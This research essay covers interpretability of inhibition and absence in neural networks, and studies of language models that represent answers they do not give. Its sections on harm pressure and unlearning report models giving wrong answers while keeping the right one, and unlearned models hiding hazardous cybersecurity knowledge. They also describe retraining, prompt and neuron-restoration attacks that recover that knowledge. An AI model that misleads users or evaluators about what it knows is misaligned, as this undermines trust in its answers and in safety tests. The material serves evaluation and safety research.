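The result is worse with the Swish function, which many current language models use, because Swish is not quite flat below zero. At −3, its gradient is about −0.09. Gradient × input therefore gives the inhibitor a score of +0.44, as if it had raised the output, even though removing it would raise the output from −0.14 to 1.76.

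Work on language models often uses gradient shortcuts such as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching on every component without running each patch. *AtP* gives a way to bound the probability that such estimates still miss important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all heads with attribution patching and correcting only the estimates that a reliability score marks as suspect. The correction accounts for changes in the gradient, but it would not help with the ReLU unit above, because the function is flat around −3 and the change in its gradient is also zero. Only an intervention large enough to push the sum above the threshold reveals the inhibition.

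### Explaining a decision by what is missing

These problems concern inhibitors that are active during the run. A different problem arises when the model's answer depends on something missing from the input. Doctors routinely base diagnoses partly on missing symptoms, which they call pertinent negatives. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum, probably has flu rather than pneumonia.

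*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) looks for pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence contributes to a neural network's decision. For a handwritten digit classified as a 3, the method searches for the smallest addition to the image that would change the classification. In one case this was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. The explanation is then that the network classified the image as a 3 because certain strokes are present and this line is absent.

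The search minimizes a sum of penalties on the added pixels, δ:

c · max(lead, −κ) + β · Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ · (reconstruction error)

The lead is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so the first penalty pushes the image toward a different classification. The constant κ sets the margin by which the other class must outscore the original. The next two penalties keep the addition small. The last penalty uses a separate network, trained on real digits, to reconstruct the altered image, and a large error suggests that the image no longer looks like a digit. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms.

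A pertinent negative differs from a negative attribution. A stray mark that makes a 3 look less like a 3 receives a negative attribution because it is evidence against the classification. The missing line is a pertinent negative because its absence is evidence for the classification. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why the network chose 3 mainly wants evidence for that choice.

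The method requires a clear definition of what counts as absent. For white digits on a black background, a missing stroke is a group of black pixels. In a photograph, black doesn't reliably mean that something is absent, because black pixels may be part of an object such as a dog's nose. The search also works on the network as a whole and does not show which units respond to the missing stroke.

### Neurons that encode an absence

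In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues define absence for a single neuron. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without the concept

A network can encode the absence of a concept by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a source of positive input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron for Irish setters receives +3 from a unit that detects red fur and −4 from a unit that detects a spaniel's snout. If the image shows red fur but no spaniel's snout, the neuron's activation is 3. If it shows both, the inputs sum to −1 and the activation is 0. The positive input can also come from a constant or from an average over the previous layer.

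Standard attribution cannot show the second half of this explanation. A photograph of an Irish setter contains no spaniel snout, so no pixels can receive the negative score, and the method highlights only the red fur. Feature visualization, which searches for the input that activates a neuron most strongly, fails in a similar way because the best image for this neuron contains as little of a spaniel's snout as possible.

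Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. Non-target attribution calculates the attributions for "Irish setter" on images of other classes. On images of spaniels, for example, the snout receives a negative score. Feature visualization by minimization searches for the input that gives a neuron its lowest value. It uses the value before the activation function, because afterward a strongly inhibited neuron and one that is not excited both have a value of zero.

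They first tested the remedies on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew how it worked. It imitates a fruit fly circuit that distinguishes sideways motion from looming motion, which spreads in several directions at once as a predator approaches. The network compares two video frames and detects motion to the right and to the left. Its first output weights rightward motion by 1 and leftward motion by −1, and its second averages the two.

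Integrated gradients and the most activating image patch explained the second output correctly, but for the first output they showed only the rightward motion. When the researchers calculated attributions for the first output on the video with motion in both directions, the leftward motion received negative scores. The least activating patch also showed leftward motion.

Hesse and colleagues then trained a small network to classify whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colors. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Adding a green pixel lowered this output's average value from 0.22 to −0.11. Standard attribution highlighted only the other pixels, while non-target attribution highlighted the green one. The researchers also tried an existing method that finds which patch to swap between two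 images to change the classification. It found the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argued that a unit's least activating images can be misleading. A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its input is −1 or −100, so the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. A negative weight matters only when something else would otherwise activate the unit. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the least activating images for units in the first layer looked like color-reversed versions of the most activating ones. In late layers, the two sets seemed unrelated. People could learn to predict one from the other in the first layer but not in later ones.

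They therefore looked for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. For each image, they calculated gradient × activation for every unit in an earlier layer and added up the positive and negative scores separately. The unit's value before ReLU is then roughly

total excitation − total inhibition

An image with excitation of 9 and inhibition of 10 gives −1, as does one with 0.1 and 1.1. Without the inhibition, the unit would activate strongly only for the first image. This calculation uses the value before ReLU, so the unit's own threshold doesn't set the gradient to zero.

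One of their examples was a unit that detects curves in a certain orientation. Patches of uniform color neither excited nor inhibited it. In some tense images, one region contained a curve that excited the unit and another contained a curve that inhibited it. In others, the same region did both, which made the images harder to interpret.

Superposition complicates this approach. When features have overlapping directions, an unrelated feature can slightly excite a unit, and the network may use negative weights to cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that computed the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, enough for an exact solution, each output received attributions only from its own input. With fewer neurons, outputs also received large positive and negative attributions from unrelated inputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1,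 the same images produced strong excitation and inhibition in many units. Interference would produce this pattern, so an image that both strongly excites and inhibits a unit does not always indicate a meaningful relationship between two concepts.

### How common encoded absences are in image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues' test of their least activating patches partly answers the first objection. For each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image) in a classifier's last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The images already excited the channel, so an inhibitory patch would create the tension between excitation and inhibition that Hamblin and colleagues wanted to study. The table gives average activations for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50,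 and for ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes images. The scales differ between models.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In all three models, the least activating patches lowered the average activation more than random patches did. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and for 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last blocks of layers and smaller in between.

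The high proportions are less surprising given that the definition counts any pattern that lowers a neuron's activation, and that the researchers chose the patches that gave the lowest activations. Some of the inhibition could also come from superposition. In three channels that Hesse and colleagues examined, the inhibiting concepts came from classes closely related to the one the channel supported. A channel for Border Collies, for example, responded negatively to features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. That would help the model tell similar breeds apart. However, Hesse and colleagues selected three of the eight least activating patches for each channel by hand to make the pictures easier to interpret.

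They also checked whether the inhibition affects the final classification. For each correctly classified image, they found ResNet-50's most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the classification in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another dog also provides positive evidence for that dog. When the researchers capped every neuron's activation at its original value, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. This stricter comparison measures inhibition better, and it shows a real but much smaller effect. It probably understates the total effect of inhibition, since the patches targeted only one channel per image.

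### A shortcut that relies on absence

A model can learn a misleading association from something that is missing. In a public collection of skin lesion images, colorful patches often appear next to benign lesions. A model trained on these images may learn that a patch means "benign" and that the absence of a patch means "malignant".

Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. One correction that other researchers had proposed adds a penalty during training whenever the patch receives a large attribution for the correct class, "benign". Hesse and colleagues extended it to the attribution for "malignant" on the same images, which is a non-target attribution. They tested each model on images with the same bias, with no patches, and with patches only on malignant lesions:

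| Correction during training | Same bias | No patches | Reversed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Presence only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

Without a correction, the model relied almost entirely on the patch. With the presence-only correction, it did better but recognized only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them. In a benign image with a patch, the patch still had a negative attribution for "malignant". Penalizing both attributions raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

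Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, because its accuracy on images without patches matches that of a model trained on unbiased data. But the reversed test suggests that some bias remains, since 59% is well below 81%. The extended correction also did better on the reversed test when only half of the training data had the bias, and when the model was an image transformer. It roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

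### Attribution graphs and the features they leave out

For language models, Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs, which trace an output back through the features that produced it. A graph describes one prompt and one predicted token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features that are active on the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the sparse features fail to reconstruct. Each edge has a signed strength:

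edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The sum is exact because the method holds the attention weights and the normalization divisor at their values from the run. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so it is pruned by removing nodes with little influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by only 20%.

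Feature activations are never negative, so a negative edge always comes from a negative weight. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero receives +5 from one feature and −2 from an inhibitor. It activates at 3, and the graph shows both edges. If the inhibitor contributes −6 instead, the sum is −1 and the feature's activation is 0. The graph then has no node for the feature, so it can't show the negative edge. Pruning may also remove the inhibitor if its only important effect was on this feature. A graph can therefore show an inhibitor that weakens a feature but omit one that reduces its activation to zero.

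*DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator. Negative edges in the graphs revealed that some active features suppressed a competing concept. Switching the picture from one concept to the other required changing these suppressors as well as the features of the concept already in the picture.

Output tokens can also be missing from an attribution graph. The free tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) draws these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or a smaller set if that already covers 95% of the probability. If a suppression head pushes a token out of this group, the graph has no node for it. The user can add the token, or trace the difference between its logit and another token's, but has to think of the token first.

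Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features and inhibitory circuits among the main limitations of their method. Sparsity makes the graphs manageable, but it relies on the assumption that only active features matter. Their counterexample is that known names keep "can't answer" features inactive in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher who already suspects that particular inactive features matter can add them to the graph, but this gives up one of the method's main advantages, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

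The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they don't solve the problem by themselves because many of them are side effects of superposition and have no real function. One way to filter these out is to keep only weights between features that are often active together. This also discards the weight between two features if one always prevents the other from activating, because the two are never active together.

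### Recovering an inactive feature with a second prompt

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin and looking for features active on at least one of them. About a hundred features are active at each token position, so this reduces the search from tens of millions of features to perhaps a few thousand.

The second step resembles non-target attribution. The Batkin graph shows what activates the "can't answer" features, but not that a known name would inhibit them, because the prompt contains no known name. Adding these features to the Jordan graph reveals the negative edges.

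Comparing two prompts can reveal a suppressed feature only if the feature is active on one of them. If the prompts differ in more than one way, the comparison also turns up features unrelated to the question. Ameisen and colleagues suggest an approach that needs only one prompt, which is to ablate active features and see which inactive ones turn on. This can miss a feature that has more than one inhibitor. If a feature receives +4 and two inhibitors contribute −6 each, removing either one still leaves the sum at −2, so the feature stays inactive. Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation in a similar way.

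*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) tests a more direct measure in five open models. The measure is a score that combines how strongly the input drives a feature with how strongly active features suppress it.

Comparing two prompts can also show that suppression plays only a small part. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared each component's contribution on a prompt with its contribution on a negated version. Attention in the middle layers promoted a representation of the negated concept and suppressed the original answer only weakly. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that negation often reduces the support for an answer instead of adding a strong negative contribution. The comparison sometimes failed because the sparse features were hard to interpret or the reconstruction error received all the attribution.

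A second prompt is less useful for explaining attention, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" as the next word, but not why the model attended to it. For the same reason, a graph of GPT-2 Small would leave out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, even though they are active. A second prompt could show that the contribution from "John" changes, but not what redirected the attention.

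### How far the results on images carry over

Language models can clearly encode absences. The "can't answer" features meet Hesse and colleagues' definition because adding a familiar name lowers the features' activation. They also match the construction, which combines a positive source with a negative weight and isn't specific to images. Here the chat format is the positive source, and known-name features are the inhibitors.

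Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models for future work. Of their three classifiers, the image transformer is the closest in design to a language model, and it had the lowest share of neurons with a significant effect. Without a comparable test on text, we can't assume that the proportion is as high in language models as in ResNet-50, where they found that nearly all channels encode an absence.

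Minimization also needs to be adapted for language models. In a ReLU network, a low value means that the neuron is inactive, but in the gated neurons of many language models, a large negative activation can be as strong a signal as a large positive one. Hesse and colleagues warn that when a neuron can output strong values of either sign, it isn't clear which direction stands for presence and which for absence. A researcher would have to examine both extremes. Sparse features have activations that stop at zero, so the search would have to use the sum computed before the threshold is applied.

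Non-target attribution requires inputs that contain the missing concept. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and labeled pictures of each, but calculating every class's attributions on every image can still be impractical for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hesse and colleagues showed that ten images per channel, chosen because they contain the channel's least activating patches, give stronger negative attributions than ten random images (178 compared with 112 on average). A language model has no fixed list of classes, and a prompt could be missing a practically unlimited number of concepts.

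Finally, the definition compares the same input with and without the concept. A patch in the corner of a photograph covers what was there but leaves most of the picture unchanged. In text, adding a single word such as "not" can change the meaning of everything around it. Pairs of prompts that differ only in a name come closer to the comparison the definition requires.

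## Knowledge that is present but blocked from the answer

A model that answers wrongly may still represent the right answer. Researchers at Anthropic found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user stated a harmful purpose before asking a question. Similarly, many models that developers have trained to forget hazardous facts fail tests on those facts but retain much of the knowledge.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

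Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) with it. The researchers call this effect harm pressure and describe their results as preliminary.

Guessing between two options would give about 50% accuracy. The model did not reliably pick the wrong answer, because its accuracy would then have been close to zero. The average doesn't show whether the model was close to guessing on every question or reliably right on some and wrong on others.

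When Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, the user could see that it hadn't answered. Under harm pressure, the model picks a letter as usual, so the user can't tell that any knowledge is being blocked.

### Where the error arises

Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found attention heads that carry the letter of the right option to the answer, which Goel and colleagues call answer selection heads. Their queries contain a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question, and their keys at the right option contain a "correct answer" feature. Together, these features raise the attention score for the right option, and the heads then copy its letter.

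Goel and colleagues tested whether the harmful statement changes which option the model represents as correct. They added up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over the tokens of each option. The statement lowered the total for the right option, but in about 93% of cases that total was still higher than the wrong option's, so the model usually still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. The researchers have not yet explained the remaining 7%.

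A later component, such as the final MLP layer, could also replace the right letter after the heads select it. The heads would then still attend mostly to the right option. Under harm pressure, they often attended more to the wrong option, so the error arises before a late component could reverse the answer. Copy suppression, by contrast, acts on a word that earlier components have already promoted.

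Goel and colleagues therefore looked for something that interferes with the heads' attention. They found that refusal features in the queries interact with harm-detection features in the keys and lower the attention score. They named one prominent refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because, in a broad collection of text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

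### A block made of two features

If we write a head's query and key as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = Σ (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight of the pair)

The weight is positive for pairs that raise attention and negative for pairs that lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "answer needed" and "correct answer" together contribute +4 at the right option and +1 at the wrong one. "Refuse and redirect" has an activation of 2 when the user states a harmful purpose and 0 otherwise, and its weight with the harm feature is −1. The table shows the scores when the harm feature's activation is 2 at the right option and 0.25 at the wrong one, and when it is 2 at both:

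| | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | +4 | +1 | 95% |
| Harmful purpose, right option seems more harmful | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 38% |
| Harmful purpose, both options seem equally harmful | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 95% |

The "refuse and redirect" feature has the same activation in the last two rows, and so does the harm feature at the correct option. Yet the head attends to the wrong option in only one of those rows. To detect the block, a researcher also needs the weight between the two features and the harm feature's activation at the other option.

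Goel and colleagues calculated how 1,000 random pairs of features interact to affect the attention score of a typical answer selection head. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of these pairs. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, which the researchers had considered its natural target. "Refuse and redirect" therefore lowers attention to content that seems harmful, whether or not it is correct. The correct option presumably loses more attention because it is the one that would help the user do harm.

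Steering supports this account. When the researchers subtracted the "refuse and redirect" feature while the model ran, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only the queries of some middle-layer attention heads, which is good evidence that the feature acts through those heads. The earlier 93% is a different measure, the share of cases in which the "correct answer" feature favored the right option.

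Other results fit less well. In the invented example, removing the harm feature from the right option would also restore the right answer, but subtracting the harm-detection feature there in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not consistently do so. Adding the feature to the wrong option, to make that option seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that several features across many layers may represent harm, so that suppressing one is not enough. Part of the model's activity that their features fail to reconstruct also interacts with "refuse and redirect", in ways they don't yet understand.

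Like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, this mechanism redirects attention, so an attribution graph would show the heads copying the wrong letter but not why they attended to it.

### A refusal habit in an unusual setting

The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have produced the effect, but Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

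The researchers found related interactions in other kinds of requests. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, the model typically refers the user to a doctor, and by default does not attend to the words describing the symptoms. When a user asked for a fake invoice, the model offered a template for a legitimate one. The researchers think similar interactions are at least partly responsible.

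In an ordinary conversation, redirecting means offering something less harmful, and the user can see the change of subject. When a question has two options, the model can only redirect to the wrong answer. A general habit of redirecting could therefore produce false answers in this format even if training never rewarded them. Goel and colleagues asked whether the model reasons in several steps about how to withhold the answer. The mechanism they found doesn't require such reasoning, though they describe only the main part of what happens.

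### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain information, while preserving its other abilities. Developers may use it to remove private data or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They often check the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. A score near that level can make the knowledge seem gone even if the model still has it.

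Shone and Dunlap took publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and compared their neurons with those of the original model. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

The study scored 23 models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP in two ways. The usual way checks which letter the model chooses, and some models scored close to 25%. The other compares the probability the model gives to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

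To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to recognize the correct answer, link it to its letter, and give that letter the highest score. Unlearning can disrupt the last two steps while leaving the model's preference among the answers largely intact.

"Most questions" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, so the 14 models may have lost some knowledge. A model with none of the knowledge would still rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or more often if the wording hinted at it. It is also hard to tell from the count whether the other nine models lost the knowledge or block it more thoroughly.

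### Late suppression and disruption by topic

The study found two main ways that unlearning hides an answer. In one, the model seems to arrive at the right answer partway through its layers, and the last layers, near the output, then make it less likely. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all work this way. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's prediction error on the unwanted text. NPO (negative preference optimization) penalizes unwanted responses relative to a reference copy of the model, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it.

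With these methods, a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and with TAR several hundred times more active. Someone searching for a neuron that responds specifically to hacking would probably overlook these neurons. Comparing their activations with those of the original model makes them easier to notice.

The other mechanism disrupts the model's internal computation when it reads text about cybersecurity, but not when it reads about other topics. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test appear to work this way.

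| | Late suppression | Disruption by topic |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Neurons active on all text become much stronger | Cybersecurity text disturbs the computation |
| Where the answer is lost | Near the output | Possibly before the model has worked it out |
| Reported for | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR | Methods with the lowest letter scores |

Intervening on a model's internal state can test whether the knowledge survived. In models trained with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions moved the internal state in a common direction. Canceling this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Canceling one shift cannot supply thousands of technical facts, so the models must have retained most of what they needed.

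In several models, the researchers also returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. By comparison, Shone and Dunlap found in the companion study that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. According to 新智元, the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A block shared by many facts explains the recovery more easily than separate erasure of each cybersecurity fact, because restoring a few dozen neurons would be unlikely to bring back several separately erased facts.

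The companion study also gives an idea of what happens when a fact is removed. Intervening on the neurons that help a model recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it name Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer who fit the remaining clues, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. In the 14 unlearned models, by contrast, the right answer usually remained the preferred one.

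### Spurious unlearning neurons

A model can stop giving an answer because the neurons that support it have weakened or because other neurons now suppress it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yang, Kim and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart. They use the term "spurious unlearning neurons" for neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted answer.

Invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that an answer has a total positive influence of 5 and a total negative influence of 1 before unlearning:

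| | Before unlearning | After erasing | After hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| Negative influence | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Sum | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum if later training halves the negative influence | +4.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Erasing an answer and hiding it lead to the same output at first. But if later training weakens the neurons that suppress the answer, the hidden answer recovers more than half of its original support, while the erased one remains weak.

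Yang and colleagues used gradient × input to measure each neuron's influence on the answer's probability. They counted every number in the hidden layers as a neuron, including those in the queries and keys of attention heads. For each neuron, they compared the strongest positive and negative influences before and after unlearning, averaged over the facts the model was supposed to forget. They then added up the changes for the most affected neurons.

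The facts were about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from, and the model was an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Negative influence generally grew much more than positive influence shrank. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts the model should keep, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new negative influence arose mainly in the queries and keys, where it can cut the connection between a question and the words that would help answer it. The harm-pressure block in Claude 3.5 Haiku acts at the same point, changing what a head attends to.

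Part of the growth in negative influence may come from how influence is measured. The gradient of a probability P with respect to the token's own logit is P × (1 − P), which is 0.09 when P is 0.9 and 0.22 when P is 0.33. So as a model becomes less confident in an answer, neurons can seem more influential in both directions even if their behavior hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues did find that positive influences also grew after gradient difference, but they interpret this as competition between neurons that support the answer and neurons that oppose it.

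They also used the logit lens to compare the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one at each layer. If the model had forgotten the answer, the right one should rank higher half the time. After gradient difference, it ranked higher only about 20% of the time in some later layers. Choosing the lower-ranked answer would therefore be correct about 80% of the time, so those layers still contain information about which answer is right. Checking only that the right answer no longer ranked first would miss this.

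### What further training brings back

Retraining is a test that does not depend on attribution. Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. If the remaining facts were gone, learning a few others should not bring them back. In a separate test, they used 1,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to the celebrities.

They included only questions that the model answered wrongly after unlearning, so accuracy started at 0%. The table gives the highest accuracy that Llama 3.2 reached during retraining with five of the seven unlearning methods they compared:

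| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of forgotten facts | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Each question had three options, so a model that forgot its wrong answers and guessed at random would score about 33%. Only higher scores are good evidence that the knowledge survived. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU clearly exceeded this level after retraining on some of the forgotten facts. With NPO, Llama 3.2 didn't, but Qwen 2.5 reached 47.9% after retraining on 30% of the facts.

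The evidence that unrelated training brings facts back is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. In that test, no method exceeded 33.3% on Llama 3.2, and only gradient ascent rose far above chance on Qwen 2.5, reaching 63.6%.

They repeated the experiment with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, whose facts a model can learn only from the researchers' own training. Here the score measures how closely the model's answer matches the reference. It was about 90 before unlearning, and RMU lowered it to 14. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised it to 88 on the others, while retraining on unrelated instructions raised it only to 20.

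The last row in the table is Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

objective = unlearning loss + λ × (change in negative influences since the previous step)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages new suppression of an answer, so training has to weaken the neurons that support the answer. In Llama 3.2, positive influence then fell in many parts of the network, and the logit lens showed the right answer at about 50%, the level expected by chance. On TOFU, however, retraining on a tenth of the questions still raised the score from about 18 to 32. The increase was smaller than with the other methods, but it suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

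Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger got a similar result in an earlier experiment, in 2024. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that could not be inferred from those. According to 新智元, accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

### Recovery through prompts alone

Retraining requires access to a model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. Other studies tested whether rewording the questions is enough to recover blocked knowledge. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained Llama 3.2 on TOFU's 200 invented authors. They then used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, four methods that change the model's weights, to make it forget two of those authors. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

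*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post, reports that several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on Forget Quality, a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never saw the information. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts designed to draw out the forgotten facts, and a third judged how much of the reference answer each response revealed. Between 72.8 and 84.3% of responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning.

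The leak rates probably overstate how many facts the models recalled in full, because a response counted as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2, which a partial answer could reach. When the researchers checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. The leak rate also depended heavily on the method of attack. Asking the questions in seven other languages produced a leak rate of only 2.95%, so the block was not tied to English wording.

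Jang, Hossain and colleagues reached more mixed conclusions in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025). They tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They compared the letter each model wrote with its logits for the four answer letters, and trained linear probes to read the right answer from the residual stream.

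One method, ELM (erasure of language memory), clearly suppressed knowledge that was still there. The original Zephyr model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and the ELM version about 30%. Changing the prompt without altering the question raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%. The probe, the logits and the written answers all improved. No other method showed a comparable recovery.

RMU and TAR held up much better against rewording. After RMU, the probes recovered no meaningful information about the right answers. The logits of the four answer letters also closely matched the letters the models wrote, so Jang and colleagues found little sign that format alone hid an answer. They suspect that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge reflect formatting problems.

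With RMU, for example, only 40% of the model's answers were a single letter, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses, with an expected accuracy of 25%. The overall score was therefore about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, even though the model did noticeably better than guessing when it answered with a single letter.

The models trained with TAR and three other methods resisted rewording, but they also did worse on general questions. Jang and colleagues note that these models may resist rewording partly because they have become less capable overall.

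### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a run

These findings seem to conflict. Jang and colleagues found no trace of the answers after RMU, but Yang and colleagues brought many answers back by retraining RMU models. TAR resisted rewording, but Shone and Dunlap list it among the methods that suppress answers late. The studies used different models and facts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

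The studies also tested different things. A probe reads the activations from one run. If a question about biosecurity disrupts the computation early, the model may never compute the answer on that run, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. The weights could still contain the knowledge, and retraining that removes the disruption would make it usable again. Failure to recover the answers by rewording the questions is also consistent with a block that works for every wording the researchers tried. Jang and colleagues did not compare the probabilities of the full answers, the test that revealed surviving knowledge in 14 of the 23 cybersecurity models.

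"Withholding" means that the model represents an answer but doesn't give it. The term fits harm pressure, where the "correct answer" feature usually favors the right option during the same run, and late suppression, where the answer seems to form in earlier layers. It fits less well when a model's computation breaks down as soon as it reads about a topic, because the model retains knowledge in its weights but may have no answer to withhold.

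### Trained blocks and chosen ones

Both the harm-pressure mechanism and unlearning can mislead people. A user who receives the wrong letter doesn't learn that the model represented the right one, and a developer who sees a score of 25% may believe that hazardous knowledge is gone. Such concealment could result from a mechanism that training built or from a model's own decision to hide something.

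In unlearning, developers trained the model to stop producing certain answers, and suppressing those answers met the training objective as well as erasing the underlying knowledge would have. 新智元 likewise attributes the hiding to training, not to the AI deliberately playing dumb. Neurons that have become 50 times more active on all text don't respond to the model's situation, and a disruption triggered by cybersecurity text depends only on the topic.

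Harm pressure is less clear-cut because nobody is known to have trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to give wrong answers to such questions. The block depends on what the user says and which option seems harmful, so it is more sensitive to context than the unlearning blocks. But the interaction that Goel and colleagues traced does not require the model to represent what the user will believe. Determining whether frontier models ever conceal information deliberately requires other evidence, such as a block that depends on whether the model represents someone as able to check its answer.

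## What activation monitors register when a model holds a concept back

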